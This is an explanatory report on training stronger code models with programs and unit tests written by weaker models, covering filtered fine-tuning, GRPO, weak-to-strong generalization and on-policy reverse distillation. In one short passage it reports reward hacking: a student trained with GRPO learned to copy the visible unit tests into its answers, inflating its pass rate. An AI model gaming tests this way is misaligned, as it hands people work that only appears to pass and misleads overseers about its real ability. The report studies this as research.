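# Training stronger code models on programs and tests written by weaker models

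## How programs are tested, and what makes their supervisor weak

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from a description in words. Developers improve such a model by training it on good programs or by rewarding it when its own programs work. Both methods need a way to decide which programs are good. People, a stronger model or a weaker model can do this. This report covers the last case, in which a weaker model (the supervisor) writes programs or tests and a stronger model (the student) learns from them.

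One practical reason to train a strong code model on a weaker model's programs and tests is that small models cost less to run, so a fixed budget buys many more programs. A more speculative reason is that people may some day have to supervise models that program better than any person does. Researchers can study a version of that problem now by having a weak model supervise a strong one.

"Weaker" means only that the supervisor scores lower on the task in question. A model's size is a poor guide to its score. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), two three-billion-parameter models attempted the same 164 programming problems. Llama 3.2 solved 46.7% of them, while Qwen2.5-Coder solved 81.5%.

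### A program, a test and two kinds of mistake

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that programs should be judged by running them. Programs with very different text can do the same job, so comparing a program's text with a reference solution works badly. They found that wrong programs often scored higher on textual similarity than correct ones. They therefore counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests. A unit test is an input and the output the program should give for it, and the unit tests for one problem make up its test suite.

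Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. For [5, 5, 3], the right answer is 3, because the two fives count once. A weak model might write `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which sorts the list and returns the second-to-last item. This works whenever the largest number occurs only once. But [5, 5, 3] becomes [3, 5, 5] when sorted, so the program returns 5. A correct program, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, removes duplicates before sorting.

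| Test (input → expected output) | `sorted(xs)[-2]` (wrong) | `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 8, 4] → 4 | passes | passes |
| [2, 2, 7] → 2 | passes | passes |
| [5, 5, 3] → 3 | fails | passes |
| [5, 5, 3] → 5 | passes | fails |

The tests in the top two rows are valid, but the correct and buggy programs both pass them, so a suite with only these tests accepts the buggy program. A wrong program that passes the tests is a false positive. The test in the bottom row is more harmful. Its author shares the programmer's misunderstanding and expects 5, so the test accepts the buggy program and also rejects the correct one. A correct program that the tests reject is a false negative.

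Test suites easily miss this sort of bug. Suppose a test author draws lists of five whole numbers at random from 1 to 100 and always works out the right answer. The largest number repeats in only about 2.5% of such lists, so a suite of ten tests misses the bug roughly 78% of the time. This is a persistent error, meaning that rerunning the suite doesn't correct it, because the same program gets the same result on the same tests every time.

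*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a real program much like the one above. The task was to return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which does not keep the order, but the program still passed every test that came with the problem. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of tests about eighty-fold, the measured success rates of the 26 models they examined fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had.

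False negatives can come from the checker as well as from the expected output. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes a contest problem in which programs must divide one number by another, accurate to within a thousandth. A model's program correctly printed the quotient to ten decimal places, but the checker compared the output with the reference answer character by character and failed the program.

Builders of test suites measure the two kinds of error with two rates. *AetherCode* (2025) defines the true positive rate as the share of correct programs that pass, and the true negative rate as the share of wrong programs that fail. Adding tests can raise the true negative rate, but it can also lower the true positive rate. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that versions of an older dataset with three and five times as many generated tests reached a true negative rate of 89.35% but did not keep a high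 true positive rate.

A program must pass every test, so a single wrong expected output is enough to reject a correct one. *X-Coder* (2026) describes setting expected outputs by majority vote among eight programs written by DeepSeek's R1-0528. On a set of tasks with known answers, the vote was wrong for 5.27% of outputs. If these errors were independent, a correct program would pass a suite of twenty tests only about 34% of the time. The errors are probably concentrated in the hard problems, which would make the true figure higher.

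### What it takes to write a good test

A useful test needs an input that exposes mistakes and the correct output for that input. A weak model can get one right and the other wrong. If the outputs are correct but the inputs don't expose mistakes, the only errors are false positives, where incorrect programs pass. Wrong outputs can also cause false negatives, where correct programs fail.

Writing a good test can also be much easier than writing the program, so a poor programmer may still write decent tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows three model-written tests for one problem: a wrong one, a correct one so easy that careless code passes it, and a correct one that catches careless code. According to the paper, the last took far less work to write than a full solution would have. In the running example, anyone can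 see that the answer for [5, 5, 3] is 3 without writing any code.

A test's expected output can repeat a program's mistake if the tester gets that output by running its own program, or by the same reasoning that produced the program. Voting among several programs helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If most of them use `sorted(xs)[-2]`, the vote gives that expression's answer, 5.

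A test's inputs and expected outputs can come from different sources. Liu and colleagues took inputs from ChatGPT, varied them automatically, and computed the outputs with each problem's reference program. "Weak-written tests" are tests for which the supervisor supplied the inputs or the expected outputs. "Trusted tests" are tests used as an experiment's standard of correctness. Usually people wrote them or checked them against programs known to be correct. Even trusted tests can be wrong, since Liu and colleagues found errors in some of the reference programs.

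### Scores and problem sets

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single program, where solving means passing every test. To reduce the noise, Chen and colleagues drew n programs per problem, counted the c that passed, and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed:

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of } \left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

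For k = 1 the bracket reduces to c/n. If four of ten programs pass, that problem contributes 0.4 to pass@1, but about 0.98 to pass@5. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. A model can often solve problems that it seldom solves on a single attempt, which matters when judging what training has added.

Five problem sets recur in the experiments:

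- HumanEval consists of 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a function to complete from its description and 7.7 tests on average.
- MBPP is a set of short, mostly basic Python tasks, 964 of them in the copy that *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes; MBPP+ checks many of the same tasks with additional tests.
- APPS has 5,000 training and 5,000 test problems, most of which ask for a whole program that reads text input and prints its answer.
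- TACO is a collection of algorithmic problems of the kind set in programming contests, with tests.
- LiveCodeBench collects recent contest problems, so that evaluators can choose ones a model is unlikely to have met in training.

A model's score on any of these benchmarks depends on the tests used, so different tests can change which of two models counts as the weaker. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval outscored it when Liu and colleagues applied their larger test suites.

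### Two ways to train on test results

In filtered fine-tuning, the supervisor first writes many programs for each problem, with some randomness so that they differ. A computer runs each program against the tests and discards those that fail. The student then trains on the remaining programs by ordinary imitation, which adjusts its parameters θ to raise the average of log p_θ(program | problem), the log-probability it gives each surviving program.

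Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, used this method mainly on mathematics, where the filter compares final answers, but also on code. They had Gemma2-9B write programs for 324 MBPP problems, kept those that passed the dataset's own tests, and trained the larger Gemma2-27B on them. Because the 9B supervisor has about a third as many parameters, they could generate 30 programs from it with the same compute as ten from the larger model.

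The tests determine which programs such a filter keeps. Suppose the supervisor writes 30 programs for the second-largest-number task, of which 24 contain the repeated-maximum bug and six are correct. A suite that includes [5, 5, 3] → 3 keeps only the six, so the student trains only on correct code even though the supervisor is usually wrong. A suite with no repeated maximum keeps all 30, so four fifths of the training examples contain the bug. A suite that includes the incorrect test [5, 5, 3] → 5 keeps only the 24 wrong programs.

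In reinforcement learning from tests, the student learns from programs of its own:

1. The student writes several programs for a problem.
2. A computer runs each one against the test suite.
3. Each program earns a reward. In *The Weakest Link* (2026), for instance, it is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
4. The training algorithm makes the rewarded programs more likely and the others less likely, and the student goes on to write new ones.

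The usual algorithm for the last step is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. It compares each program with the student's other programs for the same problem. The reward r_i of program i becomes an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group). If two programs in eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program gets +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Every token gets its program's advantage, and the update raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. Clipping limits the size of each update, and an optional penalty keeps the student close to a reference model, although *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations omit the penalty. If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and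 their rewards provide no training signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also biases training toward problems that the student almost always or almost never solves. For example, if only one program in eight passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65, whether it is correct or a false positive.

Filtered fine-tuning discards failed programs, while GRPO trains the student to make them less likely. Filtered fine-tuning also uses a fixed set of programs from the supervisor, whereas GRPO uses the student's own programs, which change as it learns. DeepSeekMath made a related comparison in mathematics and found that filtering fresh samples from the model being trained gave clearly better results than filtering samples from its starting version, with most of the advantage appearing late in training.

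A model can also exploit a reward for passing tests. The prompts in *The Weakest Link* showed the unit tests, and a student trained with plain GRPO learned to copy them into its answer, which gave it an apparent pass@1 of 92.0%.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the practice of comparing a weakly supervised student with its supervisor. They wanted a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned small models from the GPT-4 family on correct labels and had them label new examples. Then they fine-tuned larger models from the same family on those labels, errors included. They also trained separate copies of the larger models on correct labels to show what full supervision would have achieved.

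None of the tasks in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" involved writing programs. The paper used 22 language classification datasets, converted to two-way choices; chess puzzles, in which the model had to give the best first move; and reward modelling, in which it predicted which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The paper left "complicated generative tasks" to future work.

To measure success they defined the performance gap recovered:

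$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weakly supervised student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{fully supervised student} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 40%, the fully supervised student 60% and the weakly supervised student 55%, then PGR is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. PGR is 0 when the weakly supervised student scores the same as its supervisor and 1 when it matches the fully supervised student.

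Burns and colleagues found that students recovered some of the gap in almost every setting. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of it. In chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. In reward modelling, they usually recovered around 10%.

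PGR can mislead when the subject is code. When the gap between the supervisor and full supervision is narrow, small changes in the student's score move PGR a lot. If the supervisor scores 40% and full supervision gives 42%, one percentage point moves PGR by 0.5. PGR also doesn't account for the student's score before training. If the student in the worked case had scored 54% at the start, PGR would still be 0.75, even though weak supervision had added only one point.

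### Three arrangements

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor's label was the only information the student received about each example. A student that fitted these labels perfectly would repeat every mistake in them, so it could surpass the supervisor only by not copying it fully. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which means they copied some of the errors. Larger students copied fewer.

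Running a program provides information that the supervisor did not supply. For example, `sorted(xs)[-2]` returns 5 on [5, 5, 3] whether or not its author expected that. *Feedback Over Form* gives a small example without any training. Llama 3.2's score on HumanEval rose from 46.7% to 57.3% when it could revise its programs after running them. The results of those runs evidently contained information that the model had not used when it wrote the code. How much of that information reaches a student depends on who wrote the programs and who wrote the tests.

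| Arrangement | What reaches the student | What execution can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Weak programs, trusted tests | The text of supervisor programs that passed | Any supervisor error that the trusted tests expose |
| Student's own programs, weak-written tests | A verdict on each program that it writes | Student errors, where the supervisor chose a revealing input and the right output |
| Weak programs, weak-written tests | The text of supervisor programs that agree with the supervisor's tests | Slips and inconsistencies, but not a misunderstanding common to program and test |

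When a weak model writes the programs but the tests are trusted, only part of the supervision is weak, because the tests draw on human knowledge or on programs known to be correct. The code experiment by Bansal and colleagues uses this setup. The student still sees only correct solutions that the weak model wrote, so a problem it fails in all 30 attempts adds no training data.

When the student writes the programs and the supervisor writes only the tests, the student can earn a reward for a solution its supervisor could not have produced. But the reward then depends on the supervisor's judgement, and a test with the wrong expected output will penalize a correct program. Wang and colleagues also tried this, rewarding a base model with tests from a model they had trained to write them. The test-writing model had learned with the help of trusted tests, so the supervision did not come only from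 a weak model.

When the supervisor writes both the programs and the tests, a pass shows only that the two are consistent. Testing removes programs that crash or contain careless slips, but it misses errors that the program and test share. For example, if the supervisor wrongly treats 5 as the second-largest number in [5, 5, 3], both will contain that mistake and the program will pass. This setup is the closest to training on fixed weak labels.

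In all three arrangements, the student can also learn about the specification from the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes MBPP prompts that include the first test of each problem, so the student sees part of the specification before any filter or reward is applied.

Researchers have proposed, or their results suggest, four views of what this training achieves. The first is that trusted tests filter out enough of a weak model's incorrect programs for the rest to teach a stronger model. The second is that a smaller model can write tests good enough to serve as the reward, even for problems it could not reliably solve. The third is that tests repeat their author's misunderstandings. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly warns that unreliable model-written tests can mislead a model's attempts to improve itself. The fourth is that most of the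 gain comes from an ability the stronger model already had, which training brings out (elicitation) instead of teaching it a new one.

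## First view: weak programs that pass trusted tests can teach a stronger model

If a weak model writes thirty programs for a problem and keeps only those that work, the remaining code is better than what it usually writes. On the first view, a stronger model can learn from this code. The weak model can be wrong most of the time, as long as it is sometimes right and trusted tests can identify the correct programs. The students in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" were trained without such a filter.

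### How clean the surviving programs are

How much a filter helps depends on three rates. Let p be the share of the supervisor's programs that are correct, a the share of wrong programs that pass the tests (the false-positive rate), and b the share of correct programs that fail them (the false-negative rate). If the supervisor writes N programs, Np are correct, and Np(1 − b) of those pass. The other N(1 − p) are wrong, and N(1 − p)a of those pass. Dividing the correct survivors by all survivors cancels N and gives the purity of the filtered data:

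$$\text{purity} = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)a}$$

Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0. This false-positive rate is realistic, since the enlarged test suites in *CodeContests-O* pass about 11% of wrong programs. If an author with p = 0.5 writes 100 programs, on average 50 are correct and five of the 50 wrong ones pass, so 91% of the programs that pass are correct. If an author with p = 0.05 writes 100 programs, on average five are correct and 9.5 of the 95 wrong ones pass. Only 34% of the programs that pass are then correct, so a student that imitates them trains mostly on wrong programs.

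The formula is easier to use with odds. Filtering multiplies the odds that a program is correct by (1 − b)/a, whoever wrote it. With these tests the factor is ten, which raises the stronger author's odds from 1:1 to 10:1 and the weaker author's from 1:19 to 10:19. For the weaker author's data to reach 10:1 as well, the tests could pass only about one in every 190 wrong programs.

False negatives do less damage here. If the tests also rejected a fifth of the correct programs, the purity of the first author's data would fall only from 91% to 89%. The main harm would be losing those programs, and the supervisor can easily write more.

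A single average for p can hide the problem, though. Suppose the supervisor writes thirty programs for an easy task, where p = 0.5, and thirty for a hard one, where p = 0.05. About 79% of all the survivors are correct, but the figure for the hard task is still 34%, and the student probably has more to learn on that task. The rate a depends on which mistakes the supervisor tends to make, as well as on whether the tests catch them. In the second-largest-number example, a suite with no repeated maximum passes every copy of `sorted(xs)[-2]`, so a = 1 for that bug. The same suite would easily catch a program that returned the largest number.

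### Many cheap attempts against a few expensive ones

The view in its present form goes back to Bansal and colleagues, who questioned the habit of collecting training solutions from the strongest model available. They pointed out that earlier comparisons had taken equal numbers of solutions from weak and strong models, even though the weak model's solutions cost less. They held the compute equal instead. A model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations per token, so S solutions of W tokens for each of n problems cost n × S × W × 2P. Setting the two models' costs equal gives

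$$S_{\text{weak}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}} \, S_{\text{strong}}$$

The ratio is three for Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B if we assume that both models write solutions of about the same length and ignore differences in hardware.

They compared the two sets of solutions on three measures. Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of problems with at least one correct solution. Diversity is the average number of different correct solutions per problem. Their "false positive rate" is the share of surviving solutions whose reasoning is wrong, which equals one minus the purity above. It differs from a, the share of wrong solutions that survive.

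Their filter for mathematics checks only final answers, so a solution with bad reasoning can pass. For example, one problem was to find the probability that the numbers on three dice multiply to 180. Only a five and two sixes give 180, and they can fall in three orders, so the answer is 3/216, or 1/72. A model's solution used 1, 3 and 6, whose product is 18, and counted three orders when there are six. It still arrived at 1/72, so it passed the filter.

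Drawing more samples from a cheaper, weaker model should raise coverage but lower purity. Suppose the strong model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, the weak model solves it in 5%, and a wrong program passes the tests with probability a = 0.1. With ten attempts, the strong model has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct solution. The weak model gets thirty attempts for the same price and has a 79% chance. But on average only 34% of the weak model's programs that pass the tests are correct, compared with 53% of the strong model's.

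Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 9B model's data had 11% higher coverage than the 27B model's when the budget allowed three solutions from the 9B model or one from the 27B, and 6% higher when it allowed thirty or ten. The 9B model's data was also more diverse, by 86% at the smaller budget and 125% at the larger. The researchers read a sample of surviving solutions from each model and found a 7% higher rate of bad reasoning in the 9B model's.

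They then trained Gemma2-27B on each set. The 27B model did better with the 9B model's solutions than with its own, by a relative 5.8% at the smaller budget and 4.3% at the larger one. On GSM-8K, a set of easier word problems, the gains were 1.2% and 1.5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged that models trained on the weaker model's solutions reached right answers by wrong reasoning no more often than the others, so bad reasoning in the data did not seem to carry over.

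The weak model's advantage came from needing less compute per solution. When each model supplied one solution per problem, students trained on the 9B data did worse than those trained on the 27B data. Having several correct solutions to the same problem also helped. When the researchers kept only one correct solution per problem out of the thirty, coverage stayed the same but the students got worse.

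A trusted filter mattered too. Without any check, more than 65% of the Gemma solutions had wrong final answers. Filtering with a language model as the judge cut this to about 25%, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by at least 5.6. Both with no check and with the judge, students trained on the 27B model's data did slightly better than those trained on the 9B model's, reversing the earlier result. This reversal did not occur with the Gemini models. Data from the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash still beat data from Gemini 1.5 Pro without trusted answers, although two of the three students did better with five unfiltered Flash solutions per problem than with thirty-five.

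For code, the evidence is one small experiment in an appendix, the MBPP experiment described earlier. Bansal and colleagues also had the 27B model write programs for comparison, and they tested the students on HumanEval. The 9B model had higher coverage than the 27B model at the smaller budget and about the same coverage at the larger one. At the smaller budget, the 27B student performed about the same whether it trained on the 9B model's programs or its own. For the larger budget, the paper comments only on the smaller students. The 9B model did better after training on its own programs, while an older 7B model did better after training on the 27B model's. The paper does not report how many surviving programs were wrong.

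So the advantage found in mathematics does not clearly hold for code. A tie still has some value, because it suggests that programs from a model a third of the size can replace the student's own. The authors suggest that MBPP's small size and the similar coverage may explain the mixed results. The easiness of the MBPP problems may also contribute. If both models can solve most of them within ten attempts, twenty more attempts will solve few new ones.

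### Verified reasoning and small explorers

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced W2SR, a later method that stays close to filtered fine-tuning but has the weak model write out long chains of reasoning. W2SR takes one solution per problem from a small model that has already been trained with reinforcement learning, and fine-tunes a larger student on those solutions. One version keeps every solution, another (W2SR-P) keeps only those with the right final answer, and a third keeps only those with a wrong final answer.

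The training problems came from MATH. These are the scores of one student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on a 500-problem test from the same collection:

| Training of the 7B student | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| All solutions from a 0.5B teacher that scores 32.2 | 52.0 |
| Only the correct solutions from that teacher | 69.2 |
| All solutions from a 1.5B teacher that scores 59.0 | 71.2 |
| Only the correct solutions from that teacher | 79.0 |
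| Reinforcement learning on the correct answers (GRPO) | 80.2 |

The filter made a large difference, especially with the weaker teacher, where the student lost eight points without the filter and gained nine with it. The paper's measure obscures this. It is the share of the gap between the teacher and the GRPO-trained student that fine-tuning closes, which is PGR with a different upper reference. By that measure, the student trained without the filter recovered 41% of the gap even though it got worse, because it ended well above its very weak teacher.

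The teachers weren't weak in every respect, because each had learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and its solutions carried some of the benefit of that training. Yuan and colleagues, who ran no coding benchmark, found that this reasoning ability mattered more than the teacher's size or accuracy, and that even partly incorrect reasoning could help. This finding fits the elicitation view at least as well as the first view.

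Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, brought the weak model into reinforcement learning. GRPO needs varied attempts, since a group with identical rewards gives no training signal. The usual way to get them is to choose each token more randomly, but this randomness adds up over a long solution. If each token has a 1% chance of differing from what the model would otherwise have written, the chance that all of the first 500 tokens are unchanged is under 1%. Xu and colleagues argue that later steps then fit the earlier ones less well. A smaller model makes different choices consistently from start to finish, so its attempts can be different and still coherent.

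As evidence, they compared pass@k on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The larger Qwen3 models scored higher with few attempts, but the 4B model overtook the 8B model from 32 attempts upward and could beat the 14B model at around 200. A weak model may therefore offer solutions that a stronger one rarely finds, as well as solutions that take less compute to generate.

In their method, S2L-PO, a frozen small model first writes the attempts, a checker scores them, and the large student updates on the scores. The update weights each attempt by how likely the student was to write it compared with the small model. The student then gradually takes over the writing, until training becomes ordinary GRPO. Without this handover, the small model's limits hurt the student partway through training. With a 1.7B explorer and an 8B student, Xu and colleagues reported gains over GRPO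 of 8.8% on the 2024 AIME problems and about 9% on average. These benchmarks were also mathematical, and the method would carry over to code only if small models also catch up on programs given many attempts. In the MBPP experiment, the smaller model's coverage was higher only at the smaller budget.

### On-policy reverse distillation

The best code results for a student with a smaller teacher come from a method that uses none of the teacher's programs. The method, introduced in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026), starts from an existing technique called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a program and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far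 apart the two distributions are.

On-policy distillation gives the student far more feedback than a test suite does, because the teacher's probabilities apply to every token, while a test result applies only to the whole program. But the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so when the teacher is the weaker model, the student is trained to program worse than it could.

On-policy reverse distillation (OPRD) keeps the rewards from tests and uses the teacher only to change the size of some updates. It needs two frozen copies of the small teacher model, one from before its reinforcement learning and one from after. At each token, both copies produce logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Subtracting the earlier scores from the later ones shows what the teacher learned to prefer. The method also subtracts the average change, because raising every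 token's score equally doesn't change the probabilities. The result is the teacher's policy shift, Δ, and dividing it by its length gives its direction, d.

The student's own update comes from GRPO. For a token with advantage A, the update to the logits is g = A(e − π), where π is the student's list of probabilities and e is 1 for the chosen token and 0 elsewhere. OPRD measures how far this update lies along the teacher's direction, u = d · g, and enlarges that part:

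$$\tilde{g} = g + \lambda u d$$

The part perpendicular to d does not change. In the code experiment, λ is at most 0.5, so the part along the teacher's direction grows by at most 50%.

In the second-largest-number task, the student has written `sorted(` and must choose what comes next. We assume there are only three options to keep the arithmetic short. The student picks `set`, the program passes, and the advantage is 1.

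| | `set` | `xs` | `list` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probabilities, π | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Update from the test result, g | +0.8 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Teacher's direction, d | +0.707 | −0.707 | 0 |
| Rescaled update | +1.175 | −1.075 | −0.1 |

In this case the teacher had also shifted toward `set`, and the student moves toward it faster. If the teacher had instead learned the bug and shifted toward `xs`, every sign in d would flip, and so would the sign of u. The product ud would be unchanged, so the rescaled update would be the same. The teacher's shift determines the line along which the update grows, and the test result determines which way the student moves along it.

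This is why, in principle, the teacher's ability doesn't limit the student's. The rescaled update is zero only when the original update is zero, so the student doesn't stop at the teacher's level if the tests still produce a nonzero update. Park and colleagues also prove that, for small enough steps, enlarging the update adds a non-negative term to the progress guaranteed in one step. Both proofs assume that training can freely adjust the logits for a single response. In a real network, the same parameters produce all the logits, and Park and colleagues state that the guarantees do not extend to the parameters.

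Unlike in the example, OPRD treats updates that agree with the teacher differently from those that disagree at the start of training. From the first step, it enlarges updates that agree, but it phases in the enlargement of those that disagree, over 45 updates in the code experiment. A program that passes early in training may still contain poor steps, and enlarging every disagreement with the teacher would reinforce them. When the researchers enlarged only the disagreements in mathematics and logic, performance fell to nearly zero. When they enlarged only the agreements, performance improved quickly, but answers then grew longer and longer and performance declined.

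On a logic task called Knights & Knaves, a teacher that solved 29% of the problems helped a student reach about 88%, so the teacher's score did not limit the student's. But a poorly chosen shift can hold the student back. On Color Cube, a puzzle about rotating a cube, the small teacher model's answers had become much shorter early in its training. When the shift included that change, the student's answers also shortened rapidly and its score stalled at 52.5%, below ordinary GRPO. When the researchers measured the shift from a later checkpoint, after the shortening, the student reached 89.5%. This suggests that the student can still pick up the teacher's tendencies, even though the tests determine the direction of each update.

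In the code experiment, the teacher was Qwen3-8B-Base after 435 updates of GRPO, and the student was Qwen3-14B-Base, which trained for 150. Both trained on the DeepCoder collection of 24,287 problems, whose tests have some flaws, and earned a reward only when a program passed every test. Scores are percentages of programs that pass:

| | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ | CodeContests | APPS (competition) | Average |
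|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (8B) | 28.67 | 83.74 | 18.16 | 22.01 | 38.15 |
| Student before training (14B) | 22.04 | 69.02 | 8.73 | 11.04 | 27.71 |
| Student, tests alone (GRPO) | 29.03 | 83.44 | 12.64 | 17.93 | 35.76 |
| Student, matching the teacher | 29.84 | 86.29 | 16.79 | 20.92 | 38.46 |
| Student, OPRD | 31.61 | 86.63 | 18.11 | 24.16 | 40.13 |

OPRD has the best average, 4.37 points above training with tests alone. A student that combined test rewards with a separate loss for matching the teacher averaged only 36.33, so how the two are combined seems to matter.

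The teacher has fewer parameters, but it scored over ten points higher than the student did before training, so it was initially the stronger programmer by this report's definition. It counts as weak only in the sense that the larger model should eventually surpass it.

The rows are also not directly comparable. The teacher's score comes from one finished checkpoint, while each trained student's score is an average over updates 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150, which includes the period when it was still catching up. A method that learns quickly therefore gets a better average even if a slower one reaches the same final score. OPRD's average still shows that the student beat the teacher at some point, since at least one of the five scores must be 40.13 or higher.

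The average for tests alone is harder to interpret. Scores of 30, 34, 37, 38.5 and 39.3 would average 35.76, as would 33.8, 36, 36.2, 36.4 and 36.4, but the first student has passed the teacher and is still improving, while the second has stalled below it. Park and colleagues plot the final code scores without printing them, though they state that OPRD led every other trained student on all four benchmarks by update 90. They also considered repeated training runs too expensive. They checked how much scores varied when models answered again in mathematics and logic, but not in code, so the 1.67-point lead over matching the teacher could partly be luck.

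A weak model can also help without supervising anything. In *Weak-Driven Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on known correct answers while mixing in the logits of its own earlier, weaker checkpoint. The weaker checkpoint still gives some probability to plausible wrong tokens, and training most strongly suppresses the wrong tokens with the highest probability. This raised average code scores by up to 4.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The method uses no weak-written programs or test filter, so the gain does not support the first view, but it suggests that a weak model can be useful for more than its correct answers.

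### Whether trusted tests make the weak teacher unnecessary

Anyone who has trusted tests can let the strong model practise on them directly, so a weak teacher is useful only if it adds something the tests don't provide. The right baseline is the same strong model trained on the same trusted answers or tests, without the weak teacher.

| Use of the weak model | Task | Student without it | Student with it |
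|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues: filtered 9B solutions for a 27B student | MATH | Own filtered solutions | 4.3–5.8% better (relative) |
| The same, with programs | HumanEval, smaller budget | Own filtered programs | About equal |
| Yuan and colleagues: correct solutions from a 1.5B teacher | MATH | 80.2 (GRPO) | 79.0 |
| Xu and colleagues: small explorer, as rerun by Park and colleagues | AIME 2024 | 46.63 (GRPO) | 60.54 |
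| Park and colleagues: OPRD | Four code benchmarks | 35.76 (GRPO) | 40.13 |

The last two rows use averages over checkpoints, which don't separate how fast the student improved from how much it improved. In the second-to-last row, Park and colleagues also changed the method by replacing the original's untrained small model with one already trained by reinforcement learning. The average doesn't show that the student's AIME score then dropped after the small model stopped contributing halfway through training.

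The main argument for W2SR is that fine-tuning on ready-made solutions needs much less computation than reinforcement learning. With a 14B student and a 7B teacher, W2SR-P scored slightly higher than GRPO on two of five benchmarks and lower on the other three. But when Park and colleagues tried it with their own models, W2SR-P averaged 48.64 over one mathematical and two logic tasks, against 45.44 for GRPO. GRPO's figure includes its early checkpoints, so this result doesn't establish that W2SR-P leads to a better final model.

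The claim that OPRD learns faster than GRPO is well supported. Across the experiments outside code, it reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates. It is harder to show that OPRD reaches a higher final score, because GRPO may still be improving after 150 updates. In one experiment with a small student and a larger teacher, GRPO's score on AIME 2024 rose from about 25 after 150 updates to 35 after 240. OPRD was already above 41 at 150, so GRPO was still behind, but it had not stopped improving. On three further reasoning tasks, the paper describes OPRD as quickly reaching the level where GRPO eventually levelled off, which sounds more like a gain in speed than a higher final score.

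Training the teacher also takes compute. If the compute per update is roughly proportional to a model's size, and both models trained on equally large batches of equally long programs, the 8B teacher's 435 updates took about as much compute as 250 updates of the 14B student. OPRD itself adds about 12% to the time per update, as measured in a mathematical experiment. With the same total compute, the student could have trained for roughly 400 updates on tests alone, instead of the 150 in the experiment. Without that longer run, we can't tell from the code result whether the weak teacher was worth training. If a trained small model already exists, the teacher requires no extra training. Developers could reuse one generation of models to train the next, which is the main use that Park and colleagues have in mind.

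A weak teacher should be hardest to replace when the student almost never passes. GRPO then gets little training signal, however good the tests are, and OPRD cannot help because there is no update for it to enlarge. A single passing program from another model would give the student something to imitate. Park and colleagues saw this problem with a 1.7B student on Knights & Knaves, where most of its answers were invalid. OPRD and GRPO both stayed below 20%, while training the student to match the teacher reached 40.5%. The teacher there was the larger model, but they expect the same difficulty for strong students on hard enough tasks, and they suggest a short period of imitation before OPRD. A weak supervisor could provide that start only if it solved problems that the stronger student does not, and the MBPP experiment gives little sign of that at the larger budget.

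## Second view: a smaller model's tests can serve as the reward

A supervisor can write a test without solving the whole problem, because it needs the right answer for only one input, which it can choose. On the second view, a small model's tests can therefore be used to reward a larger model, even on problems that the small model could not reliably solve.

### Why a test can be easier to write than a program

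One of the model-written tests that Wang and colleagues print shows the advantage. The task is to cut a list of numbers into three consecutive pieces so that the first numbers of the pieces have the smallest sum. A program must do this for any list, but the model writing the test chose [2, 3, 4, 1], which can be cut in only three ways. It worked through all three and found sums of 9, 7 and 6, so the expected output is 6. The prompt told the model to start from an input it can handle reliably, and to change the input if it isn't sure of the output.

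Tests with easy inputs can miss bugs, though. The first piece always starts with the first number in the list, so the right answer is that number plus the two smallest of the others. A careless program might instead add the three smallest numbers in the whole list. On [2, 3, 4, 1] it also returns 6 and passes. The paper prints a second test for the same task, [4, 1, 5, 2, 6] with an expected output of 7, and the careless program passes that too. The list [9, 1, 2, 3] would expose the bug, because the right answer is 12 and the program returns 6.

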